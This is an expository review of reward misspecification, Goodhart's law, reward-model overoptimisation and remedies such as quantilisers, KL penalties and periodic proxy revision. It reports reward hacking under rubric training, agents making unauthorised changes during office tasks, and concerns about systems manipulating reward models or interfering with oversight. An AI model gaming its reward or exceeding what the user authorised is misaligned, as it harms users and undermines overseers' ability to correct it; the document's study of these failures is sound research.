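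Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. A less extreme error, such as weights of 10, 10, 1 and 1, would leave the recommender at about 15.5.

### Which real systems fit the model

The theorems assume that attributes compete, so that neglecting one frees resources for another. This is plausible in a feed, where a provocative post takes a place another post could have had. Something similar seems to happen when developers train language models against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a training run on medical questions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original's on 78.4%. As an answer covers more of the listed points,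 it can become less precise, relevant and concise, and a rubric may not list those qualities. The judges were language models, so the result shows a disagreement between two kinds of automatic grading and does not measure harm to patients.

Leaving out a preference can also cause harm when that preference does not compete with the objective, but then nothing pushes the harm to an extreme. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the model also made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer. Part of that figure comes from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question and the benchmark had no real goal to check. On clear requests, the figure was 4.1%. An extra comment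 does not help with the reply, so a model trying to finish the task has no reason to keep adding them. Models with similar success rates can still differ widely in how often they make unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and 23.9%.

Sometimes raising one attribute helps raise another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks *complements* when effort on one makes effort on the other easier. Suppose that unhappy users leave the platform, so revenue cannot exceed twice well-being. The recommender then ends with 5.96 of revenue, 7.45 of engagement, 2.98 of well-being and no diversity, for a utility of 16.4. It preserves some well-being because revenue depends on it, but less than the 5 in the best state. Diversity still falls to zero because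 it contributes nothing to the proxy.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose using such connections on purpose, an idea they take from the economists' advice to "sell the firm to the agent". Designers of a photo-tagging system could also reward it for network size, ad revenue and avoiding bad publicity. Offensive tags would probably reduce all three rewards. As with the recommender, this protects an omitted value only to the extent that the business depends on it.

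Neth's main objection to Theorem 2 concerns the floors, the lowest values the attributes can take. In the two-attribute example, a robot that starts from (2, 2) and maximises *x* alone, with a floor of zero, raises utility slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because the floor limits the loss from the omitted attribute. The harm from many ordinary side effects is limited in the same way, since a robot that ignores a rug can at worst ruin it. Neth also points out that compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, although omission can surely hurt people even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

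Neth suggests replacing it with a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that a robot that settles in a final state leaves people worse off than they started. The condition needs neither deep floors nor unbounded utility, which makes it the more convincing account of ordinary failures. However, it is stricter than necessary. The recommender doesn't meet it, because a state with no well-being can be worth up to 17.3, yet optimisation still lowers utility from 16 to 14.14. By Theorem 1, optimisation pushes all the omitted attributes down together, so it would be enough to require that every state with all of them at their floors is worse than today's.

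Both theorems also assume that the proxy never changes and that the robot keeps optimizing it to the end, but the model doesn't specify how long that takes. A feed optimized for the same engagement target for years probably comes closest to meeting all the assumptions. A training run for a language model usually keeps its proxy fixed but stops after a set time, perhaps well before the decline. The model is also too abstract to predict what a far more capable agent would do, and Marklund and colleagues are unsure whether its worst scenarios are easy to avoid.

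### Leaving everything else as it was

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything the proxy omits. The designers also have to score the listed attributes as people would, given the current values of the omitted ones. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. In the recommender, diversity and well-being would stay at 6 while the robot raised the other two attributes to 3.74, and utility would be 19.48 out of a possible 20.

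The robot has to leave unchanged many things that nobody has listed for it. Researchers have therefore tried penalising change in general, by subtracting from the reward a measure of how far the world has moved from some baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes one approach in which the baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures change by how much harder it has become to reach states that were reachable from the baseline. Breaking a vase incurs a high penalty because no later action can restore the vase.

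If the baseline is the starting state, the robot gains by preventing changes that people make. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the robot may gain by undoing its own work after collecting the reward. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

No penalty of this sort can distinguish the changes that matter from those that don't, because how cautious the robot should be depends on the preferences the designers left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot carrying boxes past a vase. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the robot should knock the vase over rather than arrive late. But if the patients also believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will hinder their recovery, the robot may be right to avoid it after all.

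### Revising the proxy along the way

The other remedy lets people check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could destroy an enormous amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. In the worst case, people do best by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, one that lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so raises the proxy.

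For such a robot, the right attributes to list are those with the highest *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = (utility gained from a small increase) ÷ (resources the increase uses)

Theorem 3 guarantees that if the proxy lists the *J* most sensitive attributes, and these are strictly more sensitive than the rest, every improvement in the proxy close to the current state also improves true utility. In the recommender, an attribute with value *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for the other two, so the designers chose the right proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four are equally sensitive, so people should stop the robot. By (7, 7, 1, 1) people should have switched proxies long ago, since diversity and well-being are now seven times as sensitive as the attributes in the proxy. The guarantee holds only if the robot moves slowly compared with the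 time between checks and doesn't interfere with people's ability to change the proxy.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best state if utility is concave and the constraint is convex, which roughly means that returns diminish and each further gain takes more resources. In each round, people list only the most and the least sensitive attribute and hold the others fixed. In the recommender, they might begin with revenue and diversity, which the robot would bring to 5.48 each. It would then bring engagement and well-being to 4.47 each, for a total of 19.9. Two more rounds would bring all four attributes to 5.

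Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to true utility, when they used a proxy because the attributes were hard to measure. The objection seems right for the recommender, since its designers left well-being out of the proxy as too hard to measure, but the second round adds it. The remedy suits designers who can measure any attribute but can handle only a few at a time. In Neth's more modest version, people only need to notice whether things are getting better or worse, and to stop and build a better proxy when they get worse. Even that is hard when the harm appears late or has several possible causes.

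Developers of language models have begun to vary their rubrics during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the model's errors while preserving the original rubric's purpose. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the rubric as written but scores the model on a random selection of its criteria each time. This random selection may stop a model from exploiting particular criteria, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

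A person hired to carry boxes would walk around the vase even if the contract said nothing about vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by the *implied terms* that law and custom add to every contract, and by the worker's fear of a bad reputation or of feeling guilty. They conjecture that any robust solution will need robots that can consult such norms, because writing them all down is as impossible as writing a complete contract. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) asks whether a system that does well on the requirements it has seen will also do well on those it has not. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model it never does, because the robot treats anything unlisted purely as a source of resources. Optimising an incomplete list can also wear away good behaviour that a model already has. Language models have learned a great deal about human norms from their training text, which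 might help them with unlisted requirements, but in the medical experiment the rubric-free judges usually preferred the answers of the model without the rubric training.

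## How harm grows with optimisation when the error stays the same

The recommender that ignored diversity and well-being made people better off at first and then worse off, even though the error in its proxy stayed the same. The change came from growing *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly training or search favours behaviour with a high proxy reward. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which more proxy reward brings less true reward.

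Optimisation pressure is easiest to think of as a number of tries. Suppose a robot draws *n* plans at random, scores each with the proxy and carries out the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. The proxy's error on each plan is the same whether *n* is 2 or 2,000. But with more tries, the robot is more likely to draw a plan that the proxy badly overrates, and if it does, it will pick that plan.

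### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. People have since applied this idea, known as *Goodhart's law*, to so many failures that its meaning has become vague. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

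*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of any high score is then error. The highest-scoring of 10 plans has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. With 1,000 plans, these averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29. The robot chooses a better plan when it has more to choose from, but its average regret, the gap in true value between the best plan and the one it chose, rises from 0.45 to 0.95.

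*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the selected plans are unlike those on which people checked the proxy. Suppose a plan's true value is *x* − 0.05*x*², and the designers, who have only seen plans with *x* between 0 and 2, use *x* as the proxy. In that range the proxy is never off by more than 0.2. But the true value peaks at 5 when *x* is 10, then falls to 0 when *x* is 20 and to −15 when *x* is 30.

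In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the proxy without changing whatever made it a good sign of the goal. Suppose pupils who score 10 points higher on a test typically know five more topics. A school that admits pupils by score will get pupils who know more, but if a teacher adds 10 points to every paper, the pupils know no more than before.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other people or machines with goals of their own. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Suppose a small bounty brings in 500 wild cobras. A larger bounty brings in 5,000 cobras, but 4,800 are farmed, because breeding is easier than hunting. The larger bounty multiplies the count by ten but cuts the number of wild cobras killed from 500 to 200.

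*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post that first set out the four mechanisms, describes the regressional kind as by far the most benign, because the option with the highest score is still the best bet. This is right when the error is normally distributed, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it can fail when extreme errors are more common. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

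As a crude example, suppose the proxy overestimates one plan in a thousand by between 100 and 1,000 and is exactly right about the rest. If the robot chooses from 10 plans, its choice is worth about 1.5, because the 10 rarely include an overrated plan. If it chooses from 10,000, about ten are overrated, and it picks the most overrated, which on average is worth roughly as much as a plan picked at random.

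### Two proxies with the same largest error

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares two proxies using an imaginary language model with five possible outputs. All rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Output | How often the original model gives it | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
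| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Each proxy's largest gap is 0.9. Proxy A has that gap on output e, which the original model gives one time in 200, and proxy B has it on output a, which the model gives half the time. Best-of-n produces the following average true rewards.

| Number of tries | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
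| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, the model usually finds output b or c within a few tries, and both are better than the most common output. By 100 tries it has nearly always found d or e, and the result is slightly worse than with no optimisation. With proxy B, optimisation does harm from the second try.

Wahi finds the same two patterns with a gradual reweighting of the outputs, a simplified version of training with a KL penalty. The true reward under proxy A rises to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting, while under proxy B it declines from the start.

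A third method, a rough stand-in for editing a prompt, can shift probability only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. This restriction protects the model from proxy A's error, and the true reward ends at 0.60. Under proxy B, the true reward ends at 0.04 because the error concerns behaviour very close to what the model already does.

The average error on the original model's outputs is about 0.05 for proxy A and 0.46 for proxy B. An ordinary test would therefore catch B but pass A, which is safe for eight tries and harmful for a hundred. Wahi cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward under best-of-n and similar methods can also keep rising as optimisation increases, or fall first and then recover.

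### Optimising a language model against a fixed reward model

Tracing such a curve for a real language model would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The researchers used its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the language model's score on the gold one.

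The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting policy. For best-of-n, that divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows slowly, from 5.9 at 1,000 tries to 10.0 at 60,000. Two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

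reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α sets how fast the gain grows at first, β sets how fast it fades, and each method has its own values for both. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Optimising beyond the point where the gain is gone leaves the model worse than when it started, which is a net loss if people would otherwise have used the starting model.

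If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would reach its peak after about 1,400 tries and lose the whole gain after about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, because each step builds on the last and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also needs more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so the same KL value represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

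The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 tries, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Normally distributed noise alone would make the gold score rise in a straight line with the proxy score, so it can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. The researchers tentatively attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional Goodhart, and most of β to extremal Goodhart, which arises as the language model produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

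Larger reward models had a smaller β, and the decline was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score for a given size. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also calculated that replacing the reward model *k* times during optimisation, using fresh comparisons, should add β*d* ln *k* to the gain. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same for each new reward model.

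A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, which is surprising given Russell's argument that capable machines do more damage with a wrong objective. The model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the difference between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This evidence comes from only two model sizes, and the larger model may have been better at imitating the human answers both had trained on, without searching any harder for high scores.

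The experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want, and the gold and proxy models may make some of the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

The same pattern appears when developers train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The proxy is then implicit in the language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to such methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward model. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, and about as well as a quadratic in *d*. Correcting for the length of answers, an obvious feature to exploit,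 did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let *M* be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and let *K* be the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from its starting point. The largest attainable gain in true reward then grows roughly as

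√min(ln *M*, *K*)

so it stops growing with *K* once the data run out, and stops growing with *M* once the budget does.

The proof assumes that every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability *p*. The starting policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so its average gain is zero.

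The limit from *K* comes from a standard inequality. If a new policy is at KL distance *K* from the old one, the average of any quantity *f* under the new policy is at most *K* plus the logarithm of the average of exp(*f*) under the old one. Taking *f* to be the gain in reward multiplied by any positive number *t*, and dividing by *t*, gives

gain ≤ *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

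The limit from *M* comes from counting. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best suitable answer among those 2*M*, of which about 2*pM* are suitable. The average maximum of *N* normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln *N*), and a slightly more careful version of the argument gives

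gain ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*))

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can get within a constant factor of the smaller limit. They compare every pair in a fixed group of about √(2*M*) answers, which ranks the whole group, and the policy favours the highest-ranked suitable answers as far as its budget allows. The same growth law holds when the comparisons are noisy, but the constant then depends on the noise level.

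The data-limited gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln *M* from 6.9 to 13.8, so the gain rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Doubling the gain from its level at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. The rough formula leaves out *p*, and including it can make the increase somewhat larger. With *p* at 0.01, the full limit rises by a factor of 1.8 between 1,000 comparisons and a million.

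In this proof, too much optimisation wastes effort but does no harm. The proxy scores each answer at its expected reward given the data, so an answer that nobody has compared gets only an average score. A trained reward model can give such an answer a very high score, which probably causes the fall in real experiments.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the peak gold score on each curve. For the smallest proxy, √ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Results were similar when they gradually reweighted the answers instead. They were also similar, with a slightly looser fit, when about a third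 of the comparison labels were flipped.

The evidence for slow growth is therefore strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* without the root fitted almost equally well, at 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted better when the comparisons were free of noise. The fitted curves also include a free constant, so the fits test the shape of the growth but not the factor of 1.4. The researchers found each peak using the gold score, which designers would not have, so a real system could easily stop too early or too late.

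### Where true reward starts to fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry behind the STARC distances to explain why true reward can rise and then fall as a robot optimises the wrong reward. In this geometry, each policy is a point set by how often it takes each action, and each reward function is a direction. The points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces, because an action's frequency can't be negative. The corners of the solid are policies that never choose actions at random.

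Suppose training starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it moves straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises too if its direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow that face, and the true reward may then fall.

The true reward can fall only if the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle φ between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. Suppose θ is 30° and both rewards have length 1. On a face with φ = 40°, each unit of movement adds 0.64 to the proxy and at least 0.17 to the true reward. On a face with φ = 20°, each unit adds 0.34 to the proxy but can lower the true reward by as much as 0.17.

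The proxy's gain per unit of movement never increases along the path, so each new face tends to have a smaller φ than the last. More optimisation is therefore more likely to do harm, even though θ hasn't changed. If θ is smaller, the path can pass more faces safely.

This leads to a stopping rule for designers who can put an upper limit on θ. They should stop when

proxy gained ÷ distance moved < sin θ × size of the proxy

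With θ = 30° the threshold is 0.5, so training continues along the face where the proxy gains 0.64 and stops before the one where it gains 0.34. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents any fall in true reward if θ is within the limit. If the designers underestimate θ, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

The researchers tested how often true reward falls in small simulated environments, including grid worlds, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 situations. They picked pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, true reward dropped below an earlier peak as optimisation increased. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so designers can't use it to estimate how often a real proxy will fail. Even after a drop, the robot may still do better than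 it did before training.

The stopping rule prevented every drop, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It has to stop as soon as any possible true reward within the limit could fall, even though most would still be rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule therefore suits settings where a fall would be very harmful. Other ways to limit optimisation, such as KL penalties, involve a similar trade-off.

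### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

True reward declined gradually in the experiments with language models, but it can also drop suddenly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found sudden drops in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, where they trained agents of different sizes in four simulated environments. The agents controlled cars on a highway, set social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks and sorted them by the kind of error.

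| Kind of error | Example from the traffic tasks | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right goals with the wrong weights | too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong ontology: a different quantity stands in for the goal | average speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope: the right quantity, measured in too few places | speed only near the merge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

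The clearest case comes from a junction where cars join a highway. Small networks learned to let the controlled car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake. For example, nine cars at 30 metres per second and one at a standstill average 27, which is more than ten cars at 25. But the people on the ramp were stuck, so the average commute became much longer.

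Misweighting did less damage than the other errors in this experiment, though nine hand-picked proxies are too few to show a general pattern. One of the harmless cases also depended on how capability was measured. When the Riverraid proxy underweighted the penalty for jerky movement, using a larger network did not lower true reward, but training an agent for longer eventually did.

In two of the five cases where true reward fell, it is debatable whether the larger network did anything wrong. In the COVID simulation, it imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its true reward fell because the researchers had included a penalty for the political damage of acting before the public could see a problem. In the diabetes simulation, the larger network lowered the patient's health risk by giving more insulin. The researchers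 counted this as worse for a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing a visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units.

Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes *phase transitions*. *Embedded Agency*, an earlier overview of problems in the theory of agents, argued that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system is scaled up.

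Later experiments give mixed evidence on how common such jumps are. Gao and colleagues found smooth trends, but they mainly varied the size of the reward model, whereas Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agent. Averaging a language model's score over many prompts could also hide sudden changes on some of them. Gao and colleagues warned that models able to manipulate a reward model might cause phase changes that break their trends.

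Karwowski and colleagues use a geometry that offers one explanation for a jump. In a small example with two situations and two actions, they trained policies on two proxies at different angles to the true reward. When the angle passes a critical value, the best policy under the proxy jumps from one corner of the solid to another. The tray robot's choice of route changes in a similar way when its weight on damage drops below 4/3. It also changes when faster wheels make route C feasible, even though the proxy stays the same.

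Results from smaller agents may give little warning of such a jump. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Each of their three detectors worked well on some tasks but did little better than chance on at least one.

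## Limiting optimisation to keep the harm bounded

Designers may not foresee a sudden drop in true reward, but they can keep the robot close to behaviour they already know is tolerable, such as what human workers do or how a language model behaved before optimisation. This does not correct the errors in the robot's model of human preferences, but it limits how far the robot can exploit them. How much harm this prevents depends on how designers measure closeness, because under some measures a robot can stay close to the known behaviour and still make a rare disaster common.

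### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser*, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), picks a good action instead of the best one. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by proxy reward and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes such a system as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

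With *q* = 0.1, the quantiliser drops the lower nine-tenths of the distribution, so each remaining action becomes ten times as likely. If actions can do hidden harm that the proxy misses, and this harm is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ usual expected harm ÷ *q*

If the average harm is 0.001 per decision, the ceiling is 0.01. Designers only need to know how much harm actions from the trusted distribution cause on average, not which actions are harmful.

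The earlier reward model was right about 999 plans and overrated one by 100. Suppose the true values of those 999 plans are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the trusted distribution makes all 1,000 plans equally likely.

| *q* | Chance of the bad plan | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 10.5 | 0.5 |
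| 0.001 | 100% | 15 | −85 |

*Embedded Agency* warns that designers who saw only the proxy score would keep lowering *q*, and asks how they should choose an acceptable risk or find a trusted distribution. It also points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantiliser will rarely hand its work to a maximiser if people in the trusted distribution rarely do so.

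Taylor also proved that no other strategy earns more proxy reward under the same cap on how much likelier any action can become. According to *when to use quantilization*, a robot that instead maximises proxy reward plus a bonus for human-like actions tends to choose a single action, and all the hidden harm might lie in that action. With a continuous range of actions, that harm has no limit.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the quantiliser's guarantee requires a limit on hidden benefits. Without this limit, the average harm from people's actions might be low only because a few very valuable actions offset many harmful ones, and the quantiliser could drop the valuable ones. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

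Carey tested quantilisers on three games, using recordings of human play and deliberately poor proxies. One proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilisers beat the optimiser in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better in the hopping game with *q* = 0.01, but somewhat worse in a driving game and a pinball game. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, but the quantilisers learned from a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the distributions that the theory describes.

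A quantiliser also inherits any harm in the trusted distribution. If people already do 0.05 units of harm per decision, the ceiling at *q* = 0.1 is 0.5 units. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. One problem is that the factor of 1/*q* applies to each decision. Over five separate decisions with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence can become 100,000 times as likely, so the bound gives little protection against harm that takes five unusual steps. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but then designers need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

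*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts the idea to a robot that moves between situations, some of which are corrupt, meaning that the reward the robot observes there is false. The robot picks at random among policies that spread their reward over many situations. If *k* of the *N* situations are corrupt and the policies collect an average observed reward of at least δ, the average true reward is at least δ(1 − *k*/*N*). With 5 corrupt situations out of 100 and δ = 0.8, the average true reward is at least 0.76, whereas a maximiser might stay in one corrupt situation and get no true reward. A robot typically spends little of its time in high-reward situations, so δ may be small, which would make the guarantee weak.

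### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually train with the KL-penalised objective from Gans's example. With β for the strength of the penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

The best policy is the reweighting described there, called an *exponential tilt* of the starting policy:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ *Z*

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the best one because the objective equals β ln *Z* − β × KL(new policy, tilted policy). Only the KL term depends on the new policy, and KL reaches its minimum of zero when the new policy equals the tilted one.

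*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. It also argues for the penalty even when the reward is perfect, because without it the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text.

Unlike the quantiliser, the tilt has no fixed cap on how much it can raise an answer's probability. Suppose a model gives a certain answer one time in 1,000, and the reward model scores that answer 1 point higher than every other answer. With β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies that answer's weight relative to the others by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the model then gives it 96% of the time. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 could give it at most 1% of the time.

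### Errors with heavy tails

Whether a KL penalty protects against a wrong reward depends partly on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) expresses the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, as it does under a power law.

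For example, suppose the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³. The new policy produces errors above a chosen threshold *t* with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behaves as before.

| Threshold *t* | Starting probability of a larger error | New probability | Gain in average proxy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
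| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

The gain stays the same while the penalty shrinks towards zero. Replacing 10 with a large enough number makes the gain as large as one likes. True reward does not rise, because the policy nearly always behaves as before and the rare exceptions score well only because of error.

If the error instead exceeds *x* with probability exp(−*x*), its tail is *light*, and raising the average error by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty can raise the true reward without limit.

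The phrase "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates the result. The theorem shows that the benefit of optimisation can vanish, not that people can end up worse off than with the starting policy. It also shows only that policies with this outcome exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely move far from the starting policy, and they are more worried about training with a cap on the KL divergence.

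The researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests a light tail. The Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models read, were also roughly normal. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings did not show clearly whether the tail was heavy or light. They also searched for strings that Starling would score very highly. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

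This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap can introduce another error. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to stop a loss from growing once it passed the cap.

Light-tailed errors alone are not enough either. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall under optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in such experiments depend on the true reward. Suppose true reward is normally distributed, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet the highest proxy scores all go to mediocre answers with large positive errors.

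### When the starting policy is only an imitation

A language model starts out as an imitation of human writers, but it assigns some probability to actions no writer would take. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time. A new policy that also takes it 1% of the time can have a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite KL divergence from human behaviour.

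In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this problem would remain even with an ideal Bayesian imitator. In a new situation, such an imitator cannot rule out that people would switch to some simple behaviour it has never seen from them. After an unprecedented event, the robot can therefore switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible proxy reward. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the goal, not on how long the policy then runs. More training data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but extremely slowly.

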